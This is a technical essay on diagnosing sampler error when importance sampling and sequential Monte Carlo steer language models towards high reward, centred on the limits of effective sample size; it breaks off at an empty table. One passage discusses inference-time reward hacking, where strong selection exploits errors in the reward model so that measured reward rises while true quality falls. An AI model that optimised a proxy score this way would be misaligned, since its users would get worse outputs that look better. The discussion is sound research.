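# Diagnosing sampler error in sequential Monte Carlo and importance-sampling alignment of language models

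## What is the sampler meant to produce, and what counts as error?

A large language model defines a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and a program generates a reply by drawing one token after another. Developers who want different replies, such as safer ones or ones that obey a formal rule, usually train the model further, which changes its parameters. Other methods leave the parameters alone. They draw several candidate texts, score them, and return one, with a preference for high scores. The simplest is best-of-N, which returns the top-scoring candidate. Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) have a more exact aim, which is to draw outputs from a particular probability distribution, the model's own distribution tilted towards high reward.

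In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) used SMC to make small models produce whatever construction a learner of English is practising, such as *enjoy* followed by an -ing form. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, this raised the share of replies containing the construction from 58% to as much as 98%, with no training. People use these methods because of results like this, but the guarantee that outputs follow the tilted distribution holds only in the limit of infinitely many candidates. With ten or a hundred, the outputs follow some other distribution, and reading a few of them will not reveal which. Sampler error is the difference between that distribution and the tilted one.

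### The target and its partition function

Call the pretrained model the base model, and write p0(y) for the probability it gives to a complete text y. A potential φ(y) is a non-negative score for that text. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, define the target distribution as

σ(y) = p0(y) φ(y) / Z, where Z = the sum of p0(y) φ(y) over all texts y.

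Z is the partition function. It rescales the products p0(y) φ(y) so that they add up to one, and each prompt has its own.

Many goals fit this form. The potential can be 1 for texts that pass a test and 0 for the rest, as with the grammar constructions. For red-teaming, which aims to find a model's bad outputs before users do, Zhao and colleagues set the potential to a classifier's probability that the text is toxic. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) targets the base probability raised to a power α above 1, which amounts to using p0(y) to the power α − 1 as the potential, with no external reward.

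In alignment work, φ(y) is usually exp(β × reward). This choice can be derived by maximizing expected reward over distributions whose divergence from the base model stays within a fixed limit. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) explains that, when the limit binds, the solution is the base model multiplied by exp(β × reward) and divided by Z, with β set by how much divergence the limit allows.

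For a pass/fail potential, Z is the share of the base model's texts that pass. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that drawing from the base model and discarding failures therefore takes 1/Z draws on average for each text kept. The kept texts are exact samples from the target, but if one text in a million passes, each takes a million draws on average.

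Adding up the terms of Z is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of twenty tokens. Generating one token at a time does not avoid the problem, because the correct probability of the next token under the target depends on the scores of all possible continuations. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) gives a formula for this probability, and its denominator is also a sum over continuations, whose number grows exponentially with the remaining length.

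Masking the tokens that would immediately break the rule at each step produces texts that obey the rule, but in the wrong proportions. Suppose a reply can open with A or B, each with probability one half, and that every completion after B obeys the rule but only 1% of those after A do. Under the target distribution, about 1% of texts open with A. With masking, half of them do, because the mask only restricts what follows A to completions that obey the rule. Loula and colleagues use importance weights to correct this distortion.

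### Importance sampling

Simple importance sampling draws K complete texts from a proposal q, a distribution that is easy to sample from, and gives each the importance weight

w(y) = p0(y) φ(y) / q(y).

It then picks one of the K texts with probability proportional to its weight. The procedure doesn't use Z, which would cancel when each weight is divided by the total. If q equaled the target, every weight would be Z and the pick would be uniform. The further q is from the target, the more the weights vary.

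With the base model as proposal, p0 and q cancel and the weight is just the potential. For φ = exp(β × reward) this procedure goes by the name of soft best-of-N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives the exact probability with which it returns a text y, a result that makes the source of the error visible:

probability of returning y = p0(y) φ(y) × the average of 1/A,

where A is the mean potential of a batch made up of y itself and K − 1 fresh draws from the base model. The target has the same form with 1/Z in place of the average of 1/A. So the sampler in effect replaces Z by the mean of a small batch, and a text with a very large potential raises the mean of its own batch and so lowers its own chance of selection.

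### A worked example

Suppose the base model produces ordinary texts with total probability 0.999 and one rare kind of text with probability 0.001. Ordinary texts have potential 1, rare ones 999. Then

Z = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 999 = 1.998,

and since both terms are equal, the target gives each kind exactly half.

If the sampler draws K = 100 texts from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to its weight, the chance that none of them is rare is 0.999 to the power 100, or 90.5%. In those runs, all the weights are equal and the sampler returns an ordinary text. In 9.1% of runs, the batch contains exactly one rare text. That text has 999/1098 of the total weight, so the sampler returns it 91% of the time. The remaining 0.5% of runs contain two or more rare texts and nearly always return one. Overall, the sampler returns a rare text about 8.7% of the time, compared with 50%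 under the target distribution.

The formula above gives the same figure. When a batch contains one rare text and the rest are ordinary, A is 10.98, more than five times Z.

The error shifts the output towards the base model, both in the example and in general. Phan and colleagues prove that the distribution of the returned text never diverges further from the proposal than the target does. In the example, the KL divergence (defined below) from the base model is 2.76 nats for the target and 0.31 nats for the sampler's output.

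The rule for choosing the final text also affects the output distribution. McCurdy and colleagues always take the particle with the highest weight, which is reasonable when any text with the right construction will do. In the example, this rule returns a rare text whenever the batch contains one, which happens in 9.5% of runs at K = 100, 50% at K = 693 and 99.3% at K = 5,000. The result at K = 693 matches the 50% target only by coincidence, and as K increases further, the rule approaches returning only rare texts. Drawing a particle with probability proportional to its weight instead converges to 50% as K grows.

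### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling spends its whole budget before it looks at a single score. SMC looks earlier. It holds K partial texts, called particles, and repeats three operations until the texts are complete:

1. Extend. For each partial text x, draw one more token a from the proposal q(a | x).
2. Weight. Give each lengthened text xa the incremental weight [p0(a | x) / q(a | x)] × [ψ(xa) / ψ(x)].
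3. Resample. Draw K particles, with replacement, from the present K in proportion to their weights. Some partial texts now exist in several copies, and others are gone.

The twist function ψ estimates the expected potential of a partial text's completions. At the last token, the true potential φ(xa) replaces ψ(xa), and the procedure of Zhao and colleagues does not resample. Instead, it keeps the K finished texts with their final weights and picks one as in importance sampling. Many implementations resample only when the effective sample size, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, drops below a threshold, and they multiply the incremental weights together between resampling steps.

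The first factor of the incremental weight corrects for drawing the token from q instead of the base model. The second measures how much that token changed the text's prospects, as estimated by the twist function ψ. If a text runs to its end without resampling and ψ starts at 1, the twist values cancel between successive steps, leaving the ordinary importance weight, p0(y) φ(y) / q(y). A bad twist function therefore does not change the distribution that SMC approaches as K grows. But it makes the sampler copy and delete the wrong partial texts, which may matter a great deal at practical values of K.

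The best possible twist is the expected potential over all the ways the base model might finish the text. With this twist, the intermediate distributions match the target's distribution over partial texts. But computing it requires the same intractable sum over continuations as before, so every practical twist is an approximation. Zhao and colleagues train a network to serve as the twist. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, study the use of a process reward model, which scores unfinished solutions, as the twist. McCurdy and colleagues write short programs that reward a partial sentence for containing a promising cue such as the word *enjoy*. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, estimate the expectation by finishing a partial text several times and averaging. They do this only in a correction step, because scoring the prefix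 alone takes less computation, although the resulting intermediate distributions do not in general match the target's.

The proposal deserves as much attention as the twist, because resampling can only copy tokens that some particle has already drawn. In the worked example, suppose the first token alone decides whether a text is of the rare kind. Even with a perfect twist, a hundred first tokens drawn from the base model include no rare opening in 90.5% of runs, and SMC has gained nothing. Zhao and colleagues also use a "twist-induced proposal", which draws each token a with probability proportional to p0(a | x) ψ(xa). With a perfect twist, this proposal picks the rare opening half the time, which is the correct rate.

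The result is different if the rarity builds up gradually. Suppose a rare text requires three particular choices in a row, each with probability 0.1. About ten of the hundred particles make the first choice. The perfect twist gives each of them almost eleven times the weight of the others, so after resampling about 55 particles have made that choice. Five or six of these make the second choice, and resampling multiplies them in turn. By a rough calculation, the rare kind now goes missing in only a few runs out of a hundred, with the same K and the base model still as proposal. People's hopes for SMC rest mostly on problems of this second kind, together with a twist accurate enough to give the early steps more weight.

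### Three failures

Someone who says that such a sampler has failed could mean any of three things.

The sampler's output distribution is the distribution of the one text it returns, taken over the randomness in both the candidates and the final pick. It may differ from the target because K is finite, as it does in the worked example. Golowich and colleagues define sampling error in this way, as a distance between the target and the sampler's weighted particles averaged over runs. The error is therefore a property of the procedure, not of any single returned text.

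The particles of one run may be near-copies of each other. Each round of resampling gives heavy particles several descendants with the same opening, and after enough rounds the whole population can descend from one or two early partial texts. Ahmadi and colleagues call this lineage collapse and stress that it differs from weight degeneracy, in which a few particles carry nearly all the weight. Resampling removes weight degeneracy by making the weights equal, but the equally weighted particles may be many copies of very few ancestors. In multi-step reasoning, the problem can start early. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that process reward models give overconfident scores to the first steps, when they have little information, and a few particles dominate too soon.

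Either of these two failures can occur without the other. If a sampler draws one exact sample from the target and copies it a hundred times, its output distribution is exactly right, but the hundred particles are no more useful than one for taking a vote or estimating an average. The sampler in the worked example has the opposite fault. In nine runs out of ten, it can produce a hundred quite different texts that include none of the kind that should make up half the output.

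Finally, the target may itself be poor because the reward is wrong. Reward models only approximate what people want, and a search for high scores tends to find texts whose scores are overestimates. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bid is usually an overestimate of the item's value. They prove that, for a class of methods including best-of-N, as selection becomes stronger the expected true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. In the damaging case, it rises and then falls while the measured reward keeps rising. This is not sampler error, because sampler diagnostics take the potential as given, and a sampler that reproduced a bad target perfectly would pass them all. Such a sampler could even do more harm than an inaccurate one. If the score of 999 in the worked example were a mistake, returning the rare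 text 8.7% of the time would be better than returning it half the time, as an accurate sampler would.

### Measuring the distance

Two measures of distance between distributions recur in this literature. The total variation distance is half the sum, over all texts, of the absolute difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to each text. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of texts, so it ranges from 0 to 1. In the worked example, this difference is largest for the set of rare texts, so the distance is 0.50 − 0.087, or about 0.41.

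The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution a from a distribution b is

KL(a ‖ b) = the sum over all texts of a(y) × log[a(y) / b(y)].

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, has no upper limit, and is not symmetric. KL(target ‖ output) averages over texts from the target, so it is large when the sampler rarely returns texts that are common under the target, and infinite when it never returns them. KL(output ‖ target) averages over the texts the sampler returns. It is large when those texts are rare or impossible under the target, but stays modest when the sampler covers only part of the target well. KL(target ‖ output) is therefore the direction to use when checking whether a sampler is missing part of its target.

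The example shows how much the choice of direction matters. The potential is constant within each kind of text, so the only error is in the proportions of the two kinds, and all three measures can be computed from the rate of rare texts.

| Sampler | Rare texts returned | Total variation | KL(target ‖ output) | KL(output ‖ target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone (K = 1) | 0.1% | 0.50 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
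| Importance sampling, K = 100 | 8.7% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| A sampler that never returns a rare text | 0% | 0.50 | infinite | 0.69 |

KL(output ‖ target) is the same to two decimals for a sampler that rarely returns the missing half as for one that never does. It is at most 0.69 nats, the natural logarithm of 2, for any sampler that returns only ordinary texts in their correct proportions. Some methods that train a model towards the target have the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues note that proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning algorithm common in this work, minimises KL(output ‖ target), and they recommend estimating KL(target ‖ output) to check whether the trained model has dropped part of the distribution.

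We can calculate these figures only because the example has just two kinds of text. For a real language model, the probability that the sampler returns a given text is a sum over every set of K candidates that might have accompanied it, which Zhao and colleagues describe as intractable. They instead use bounds on log Z to bound the divergence without computing it. Most practitioners first look at the weights, which take much less work because the sampler has already computed them.

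## What does effective sample size measure, and when does it mislead?

The usual summary of the weights is the effective sample size (ESS). Divide each of the K weights by their total and call the results W1 to WK. Then

ESS = 1 / (W1² + W2² + … + WK²).

Squaring the sum of the raw weights and dividing by the sum of their squares gives the same number. ESS is K when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single text has all the weight. It equals K / (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, so for a given K it depends only on how uneven the weights are.

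The name suggests that K weighted texts are worth as much as ESS exact samples from the target. This is literally true when the potential is pass/fail and the proposal is the base model. Texts that pass then have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so ESS is the number of passes. The passing texts are exact samples from the target, so a batch of 100 with 12 passes is worth 12 exact samples. Graded potentials such as exp(β × reward) give weights of many sizes, and so do most other proposals. In those cases, this interpretation relies on an approximation from 1992.

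### Kong's ratio and its approximations

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to a technical report that Kong wrote at the University of Chicago. Kong considered the average of some quantity h over the target, where h might be the length of a text, or 1 for toxic texts and 0 for others. One can estimate this average from K exact samples, or from K draws from the proposal, weighted. Kong defined the effective sample size as

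K × (variance of the exact-sample estimate) / (variance of the weighted estimate).

If a weighted estimate has four times the variance of an estimate from the same number of exact samples, 100 weighted texts are equivalent to 25 exact samples. Both variances involve sums over all possible texts, so nobody can compute their ratio for a language model. Kong approximated the effective sample size by K / (1 + variance of the weights), where K is the number of weighted texts and the weights are scaled to have mean 1. Kong's report omits the last step from this approximation to the formula in use. Elvira and colleagues looked for a published derivation and found only a 2010 blog post by Robert, one of their coauthors.

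They list five assumptions and approximations on the way from the ratio to the formula, and most of them are doubtful for text.

1. The ratio leaves out bias. The usual excuse is that squared bias shrinks faster than variance as K grows. At the values of K that people use for text, bias can be the larger part of the error. In the worked example, where rare texts make up half the target, the weighted estimate of their share from 100 draws averages 0.087. Its squared bias is 0.17 and its variance only 0.07.
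2. The derivation assumes independent draws from one proposal. Simple importance sampling satisfies this. SMC violates it at the first resampling step, after which some particles share their openings.
3. A Taylor expansion supplies the variance of the weighted estimate. It works if the total weight of a batch stays close to its expected value. In the worked example the expected total is 199.8, but the actual total is 100 in nine runs out of ten and at least 1,098 in the others.
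4. A second expansion removes h from the result. It drops a term that vanishes only if a text's weight is uncorrelated with the squared distance of its h from the average. In alignment, h is often the reward or something close to it, and the weight is a function of the reward, so there is little reason to expect this.
5. The derivation sets Z to 1 and lifts the restriction later. For text Z is unknown, so the formula in use substitutes the batch's own mean weight for Z, and the batch's mean squared weight for its expectation. This probably does the most damage, because the expected squared weight can depend almost entirely on texts that the batch does not contain. In the worked example it is 999, and a batch without a rare text gives 1.

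Elvira and colleagues also give a stricter version of Kong's ratio, which accounts for bias by using the weighted estimate's mean squared error instead of its variance. The worked example is small enough for this version to be computed. For the share of rare texts, the mean squared error is 0.242 with 100 weighted draws and 0.25 with a single exact sample. The 100 draws are about as accurate as one exact sample, but the formula in use gives an effective sample size of 100 in nine runs out of ten.

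Because the ESS formula leaves out h, it can't show that the same weighted texts may estimate one quantity well and another badly. Elvira and colleagues give an example in which the proposal and the target are the same standard normal distribution. All the weights are equal, so ESS is correctly K, but the relative error in estimating the probability of values beyond a cut-off grows without limit as the cut-off moves outwards. Similarly, 100 perfect samples have an ESS of 100 but contain almost no information about a harm that occurs in one text out of 10,000.

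The formula also cannot exceed K, though Kong's ratio can. In another of their examples, the target is a mixture of three bell curves, and the sampler takes a fixed, equal number of draws from each. This makes the estimate of the target's mean about seven times as efficient as independent exact sampling, but the formula still gives K.

### The large-sample form

For large K, ESS has a simple relation to the distance between proposal and target. Rewrite the formula as

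ESS / K = (mean weight)² / (mean squared weight).

As K grows, the mean weight approaches its expectation under q, which is Z, and the mean squared weight also approaches its expectation. Because w / Z = σ / q, the expected squared weight divided by Z² is the sum over all texts y of q(y) × [σ(y) / q(y)]², which simplifies to the sum of σ(y)² / q(y).

The chi-squared (χ²) divergence of the target from the proposal is the sum of [σ(y) − q(y)]² / q(y). Multiplying out the square turns it into the sum of σ(y)² / q(y), minus 1. Therefore, for large K,

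ESS ≈ K / (1 + χ²(σ ‖ q)).

Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) give this derivation in one line in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*. It justifies ESS better than Kong's ratio does, as an estimate of how far the proposal is from the target that deliberately leaves out h. But *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) warns that ESS does not fully determine how well importance sampling performs for any given h.

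In the worked example, the expected squared weight is 999 and Z² is 3.99, so 1 + χ² is about 250. With K = 100, the large-sample formula gives an ESS of 0.40, which is impossible because no batch can have an ESS below 1. The formula fails here because it assumes a batch large enough to contain rare texts in about their expected proportion, one in a thousand, and a batch of 100 is too small for that. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) derives the same expression, K / (1 + χ²), from an upper bound on the squared error of weighted estimates, and notes that the bound is useful only when K is at least 1 + χ². For smaller K, the bound allows errors larger than any that could occur.

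A user who knew that the large-sample value was 0.40 would know that K was far too small. But the user doesn't know χ². All the user has is the ESS of the batch, and for K = 100 that takes one of a few values:

- With no rare text in the batch (90.5% of runs), all the weights are 1 and ESS is 100.
- With one rare text (9.1% of runs), the weights are 999 once and 1 ninety-nine times, and ESS is 1,098² / 998,100, or about 1.2.
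- With two, it is about 2.2.

So ESS takes its best possible value in the runs where half the target is missing, and drops almost to its minimum in the runs where the sampler has found the other half. Averaged over many runs it is about 91, which would look excellent in a results table. Increasing K makes the sampler better and the reading worse:

| K | Runs with no rare text | ESS in those runs | K / (1 + χ²) | Rare texts returned (target 50%) |
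|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 100 | 0.40 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1,000 | 4.0 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 10,000 | 40 | 49% |

With K = 10,000 draws, nearly every run contains rare texts. ESS is typically around 40, or 0.4% of K, but the output distribution is almost exactly right.

### ESS as a trigger for resampling

Language-model samplers mostly use ESS to decide when the weights are uneven enough to resample. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) resamples when ESS falls below a fraction τ of K. Setting τ to 0 turns resampling off, which leaves ordinary importance sampling. GenLM Control, the library that McCurdy and colleagues use, sets the fraction to one half by default. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies a similar rule to speculative decoding, in which a faster model drafts tokens for a slower one and the weights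 correct for the difference between the two models.

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much the resampling threshold matters. Its target is the base model's probability raised to the power α = 4. The sampler extends K = 64 particles in parallel, computes ESS every 64 tokens, and resamples if ESS is below 32. The paper tests different thresholds with a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy was 76.2% with the threshold at K/2, 72.6% without resampling, and one point below the best with the threshold at K.

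For this purpose ESS only has to detect uneven weights among the existing particles, which it does by construction. A high value means little beyond that, as a second experiment by Azizi and colleagues illustrates. Applying the full power from the first token makes the weights diverge early, so they raise the exponent gradually from 1 to 4. Longer ramps gave a higher ESS at the first check, but accuracy peaked with a ramp of 100 tokens and was slightly lower with 400. A likely reason is that the exponent has only reached about 1.5 after 64 tokens of a 400-token ramp. The weights are then even because the intermediate target is easy, not because the particles have progressed towards the final one.

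*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses ESS as evidence about the finished sample. Masked diffusion models fill in blanked-out tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. With four particles, the final ESS ranged from 2.65 on a set of programming problems to 3.52 on a set of mathematics problems. The paper correctly infers that no single particle dominated. It also infers that the sampler keeps "a reasonable level of particle diversity", but that doesn't follow, because resampling can leave four identical, equally weighted texts, which have an ESS of 4.

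### Why the weights cannot reveal a missed region

Any diagnostic computed only from the weights has the limitation that produced an ESS of 100 in the worked example. Suppose we draw the same hundred texts from the base model under two different potentials. Under the first, every text has potential 1, so the target is the base model itself and the proposal is perfect. Under the second, rare texts have potential 999, as in the example. In 90.5% of runs, none of the hundred texts is rare, so every weight is 1 under both potentials, and any function of the weights, including ESS, entropy and tail statistics, has the same value in both cases. A test that uses only the weights and never flags the perfect proposal can therefore flag the bad one in at most 9.5% of runs.

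If every draw lands where p0 × φ / q is nearly constant, the weights look as they would under a perfect proposal. *MDNS* (2025), which trains neural networks to sample from discrete distributions, gives a minimal example in which the target divides its probability equally between two points and the sampler always returns the same one. Every weight is equal, so ESS is at its maximum even though the sampler misses half the target. Sanz-Alonso and Wang use the same situation in a proof about required sample sizes. They let h be 1 for points whose weight is below a cut-off and 0 for the rest. If every draw falls below the cut-off, the weighted estimate of h is exactly 1 whatever the true value is, and nothing in the sample suggests any uncertainty.

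Power-SMC provides a more realistic case. It proves that the proposal that minimises the variance of the incremental weights is the base model sampled at temperature 1/α. With this proposal, the incremental weight does not depend on which token the sampler drew. Until the first resampling step, a particle's weight depends only on how uncertain the base model was about the next token at each point in that particle's text, and more uncertainty lowers the weight. An ESS near 64 then means that the base model was about equally uncertain along all 64 texts. If the base model is very confident at every step after an opening that none of the texts used, that opening could hold a large share of the target's probability without changing the 64 weights.

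But a missed region does harm only if the proposal rarely visits it and its weights are far larger than any in the batch. In the worked example, the average weight in the rare region is 500 times Z, so a region with one thousandth of the proposal's probability holds half the target. If the weights have a known maximum, that limits how much of the target a missed region can hold. Suppose the potential is pass/fail, the proposal is the base model, and all 100 draws pass. Any kind of text with a base probability of 3% or more would have appeared in the batch with a probability of at least 95%. A rarer kind can make up at most about 3% of the target, because its weight cannot exceed 1, so a full ESS is reassuring here. With weights of exp(β × reward), β = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible weight is about 22,000 times the smallest, and a full ESS is reassuring only if the weights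 in the batch are already close to the maximum.

Estimating ESS from target samples makes it easier to detect high weights that are rare under the proposal. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022), which trains neural samplers called normalizing flows, distinguishes two estimates of the large-sample ratio. The usual one averages squared weights over draws from the proposal. The expected squared weight under the proposal equals Z times the expected weight under the target, so the other estimate averages unsquared weights over exact target samples. In the worked example, half of all target samples are of the kind that is rare under the proposal, so ten of them have a 99.9% chance of including at least one weight of 999, which makes the estimated ESS collapse. The paper obtains its target samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a separate sampling method that can also miss regions. For a language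 model, exact target samples are usually what the user was trying to obtain.

### A test on neural samplers

In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) measured how high ESS can be when a sampler misses most of its target distribution. The samplers were not language models but neural networks that draw points from a distribution given only its unnormalised formula. The targets were simple enough for Xu to compute the missing share exactly.

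The first target was a mixture of eight well-separated bell curves in 16 dimensions. As a control, Xu used a sampler that reproduced one of the eight curves perfectly and never drew from the others. That curve held 12.9% of the target, so the sampler missed 87.1%. In different runs, its ESS divided by the number of draws was 0.979, 0.987 and 0.996. Xu then trained normalizing flows in the ordinary way. They covered two of the eight curves and missed between 78% and 87% of the target, with ESS fractions of 0.907, 0.927 and 0.965.

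The trained flows are more worrying because they reached this state through training alone. Their training minimised KL(output ‖ target), as proximal policy optimisation also does. A language model trained this way and then used as a proposal might therefore have the same fault and still have a high ESS, but Xu's experiments don't test that.

Xu also proves that ESS does not depend on how much of the target the sampler misses. If the sampler covers only some region, and its log-probabilities there are within δ of those of the target restricted to that region, then with enough draws ESS / K is at least exp(−4δ). For δ = 0.05 this bound is 0.82, whether the region holds 90% of the target or 1%. The large-sample formula leads to the same conclusion, because when the proposal covers only part of the target, the formula uses the divergence from that part, rescaled to add up to one.

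Missing mass lowers ESS when the sampler visits every region but in the wrong proportions, because the weights then differ from region to region. ESS is also low for a badly trained sampler that scatters its draws over improbable regions. Xu concludes that the dangerous sampler is one that fits a subset of the target very well, and such a sampler has a high ESS.

### Regions the proposal cannot reach, and regions it has not reached

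Xu's control sampler gives the other seven curves practically no probability, so more draws would not have helped. The base model in the worked example does produce rare texts, once in a thousand draws. The two cases look identical at K = 100, but by K = 10,000 the base model has drawn about ten rare texts and its ESS has fallen to about 40, while a sampler that cannot produce them would still have an ESS of 10,000.

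The required condition is absolute continuity, which means that the proposal must give positive probability to everything that the target does. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) make it central to their theory in *Importance Sampling*, and the formula K / (1 + χ²) depends on it. A language model normally satisfies it, because it gives every token a positive probability at every step. Top-k and nucleus sampling, which are common decoding settings, break it by restricting each step to the most probable tokens and setting the probability of the rest to zero, so a text that needs an excluded token can never appear. If such a setting excluded the rare openings in the worked example, ESS would equal K at every K.

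Srivastava and Darve (2026), who train proposals for tracking robots, write in *Learning to Bias* that a poor proposal with adequate support shows up mainly as increased variance of the weights. This is true with enough draws, but in the worked example the weights have no variance in nine runs out of ten, even though the support is complete.

For long texts, the distinction can stop mattering in practice. Suppose a region of the target requires fifty particular choices in a row, each of which the proposal makes half the time. The region's probability under the proposal is positive, but at about one in 10¹⁵ it is too small for simple importance sampling ever to draw from it in practice. Agapiou and colleagues study this kind of gradual breakdown, in which the target and proposal approach having no overlap as a problem gains dimensions or its data become more precise. A twist function that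 favours the right choice at each step may let SMC reach the region anyway, but again we can't tell from the weights of the surviving particles whether it did.

### What low and high readings license

Elvira and Martino (2021), in *Advances in Importance Sampling*, describe low ESS as a symptom of malfunction and add that a high value need not mean good behaviour. The claim about low ESS needs some care. Any value below K means that the proposal differs from the target, since a perfect proposal makes all the weights equal. A value near 1 means that one text dominates, so the final pick is almost certain to be that text and any average over the batch is in effect its value. Sanz-Alonso and Wang treat a low ESS as a warning that K may need to be larger, which seems the right response to the 1.2 in the worked example.

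ESS can be low even when the output distribution is close to the target. At K = 10,000, a sampler with an ESS of 40 is almost exact. Estimates can also be good when ESS is low. When Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of a normal distribution with a proposal centered in the wrong place, the formula always overstated the true ESS, and the error grew with the mismatch. When the proposal was too wide, the formula sometimes understated the true ESS, and for some widths the weighted draws were more efficient than exact samples would have been.

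The absolute ESS seems to matter more than its fraction of K. Srivastava and Darve report ESS alongside how often a filter's 90% intervals contained the robot's true state. In a localisation task with 10,000 particles, the standard filter had an average ESS of 8.4, and its intervals contained the true state only 8% of the time. A filter with better proposals had an ESS of 198, only 2% of the particles, but its intervals contained the true state 72% of the time. In a simpler task with 2,000 particles, one filter had an ESS of 377 and another 1,383, and the intervals of both contained the true state about 90% of the time. These filters are not language models, and the two tasks differ in difficulty, so the figures can't be used to set a general threshold. But they are evidence against using the half-of-K rule to judge a sampler, though the rule works well enough for deciding when to resample.

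A high effective sample size (ESS) justifies concluding that the proposal is close to proportional to the target in the region the sampled texts came from. Concluding that the sampler is accurate also requires knowing that the target has little probability outside that region. A cap on the weights can establish this, as with a pass/fail potential that most draws satisfy, and so can a few exact samples from the target. Without such information, for a steep exponential reward and K = 100, an ESS of 100 is compatible with a sampler that misses anywhere from almost none to almost all of the target's probability.

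## Do other statistics of the weights detect more?

ESS reduces K weights to one number, and another statistic might keep information that ESS discards. Statisticians have proposed the largest weight's share of the total, the entropy of the weights, ESS variants based on the maximum weight, and an estimate of how slowly the tail of the weight distribution falls off. Each adds some information, but all are computed from the same K weights.

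### The stopping rule and the largest share

A common way to check importance sampling is to estimate the variance of the weighted average from the draws, and to stop drawing when the estimate falls below a tolerance ε. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that this rule is unreliable. They assume Z is known and estimate the target average of a quantity h by the plain mean of h × w / Z. For every ε there is a sample size, which depends only on ε, at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This holds for any target, any proposal and any h whose mean square under the target is at most 1. So the rule will probably stop by that sample size, even on problems that need far more draws.

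The sample size in the theorem can be impractically large, about 2 × 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1, and Chatterjee and Diaconis don't know whether it can be reduced. Examples show the fault more clearly. Chatterjee and Diaconis draw from a binomial distribution with 100 trials and success probability 0.5, take the same distribution with probability 0.7 as the target, and estimate the average of the constant 1. Up to a million draws, the estimated standard deviation stays fairly small and misrepresents the actual error. In the worked example, w / Z is 0.50 for every text in a batch without a rare text, so the estimate is 0.50 instead of 1 and its estimated variance is zero.

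The theorem doesn't cover statistics that divide the weights by their own total, such as ESS. Chatterjee and Diaconis think these statistics may have the same problem, but they haven't proved it. They expect KL estimates to have it too, because a check that relies on accurate importance sampling is unlikely to reveal when the sampling is inaccurate.

They propose a different statistic,

Q = largest weight / sum of the K weights,

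and judge convergence by its mean q over repeated batches. Their example of a threshold is 0.01. Since Q is at least 1/K, nobody can get below that with 100 particles or fewer.

The argument for Q starts with a K that is too small, so that the largest weight in the batch is about a while most of the target lies at weights above a. If the target's log weights cluster around their mean, most of the target below a lies just below it. The sum then consists largely of a few weights close to a, and the largest is a sizeable share of it. With enough draws, the total is spread over many texts and Q falls. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that q must be small once importance sampling has converged, but their result contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used as a numerical test.

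In the binomial example, q detected the lack of convergence at small sample sizes. In Donald Knuth's problem of sampling paths that never cross themselves on a 10 × 10 grid, q was above 0.2 at 1,000 draws and tiny at 100,000.

The argument fails when there is a gap in the weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis themselves give a counterexample, in which the proposal picks uniformly among N points and the target puts just over half its probability on one of them. With N = 1,000, this is almost exactly the worked example. At K = 100, Q takes its lowest possible value, 0.01, in the 90.5% of batches with no rare text. Its mean over all batches, q, is 0.094. That would be a useful warning, but estimating it takes many batches, and so many more than 100 draws. As K grows, q first gets worse, rising to 0.26 at K = 1,000. It drops to about 0.05 at K = 10,000, when the output distribution is already almost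 right, and reaches 0.01 only near K = 50,000.

### Entropy, ESS and the maximum as one family

The reciprocal of Q is itself an effective sample size. Chatterjee and Diaconis note that Q has the same form as the ∞-ESS that Huggins and Roy proposed for SMC. Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, place it in a family with the other two effective numbers. With W1 to WK for the normalised weights, the family is

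(W1^α + W2^α + … + WK^α)^(1/(1 − α)).

Setting α = 2 gives the usual ESS. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches the perplexity exp(H), where H = −(W1 log W1 + … + WK log WK) is the entropy of the weights. As α approaches infinity, the formula approaches 1 / (largest W).

A higher α penalises a dominant particle more, so the maximum-based number is never above ESS, and ESS is never above perplexity. But ESS is at most the square of the maximum-based number, so an ESS of 50 already guarantees that no particle has more than about 14% of the weight. Perplexity has no such limit: if one particle has half the weight and a million others share the rest evenly, ESS is about 4 and perplexity about 2,000. All of them equal K when the weights are equal. For the worked example with K = 100:

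| Rare texts in batch | Share of runs | Largest share | 1 / largest share | ESS | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
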